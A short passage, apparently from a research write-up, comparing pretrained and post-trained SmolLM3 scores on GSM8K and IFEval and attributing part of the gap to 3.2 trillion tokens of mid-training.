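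SmolLM3 would have missed that target on both tests. Even with no limit on program length, the pretrained model's best scores were 24 points below the post-trained model's on GSM8K and 21 points below on IFEval. Exposure to similar problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the programs could also draw on large training sets made for these tests. But SmolLM3 was mid-trained on 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training. If its pretrained version came from before that stage, as in most of these experiments, mid-training accounts for some of the gap.
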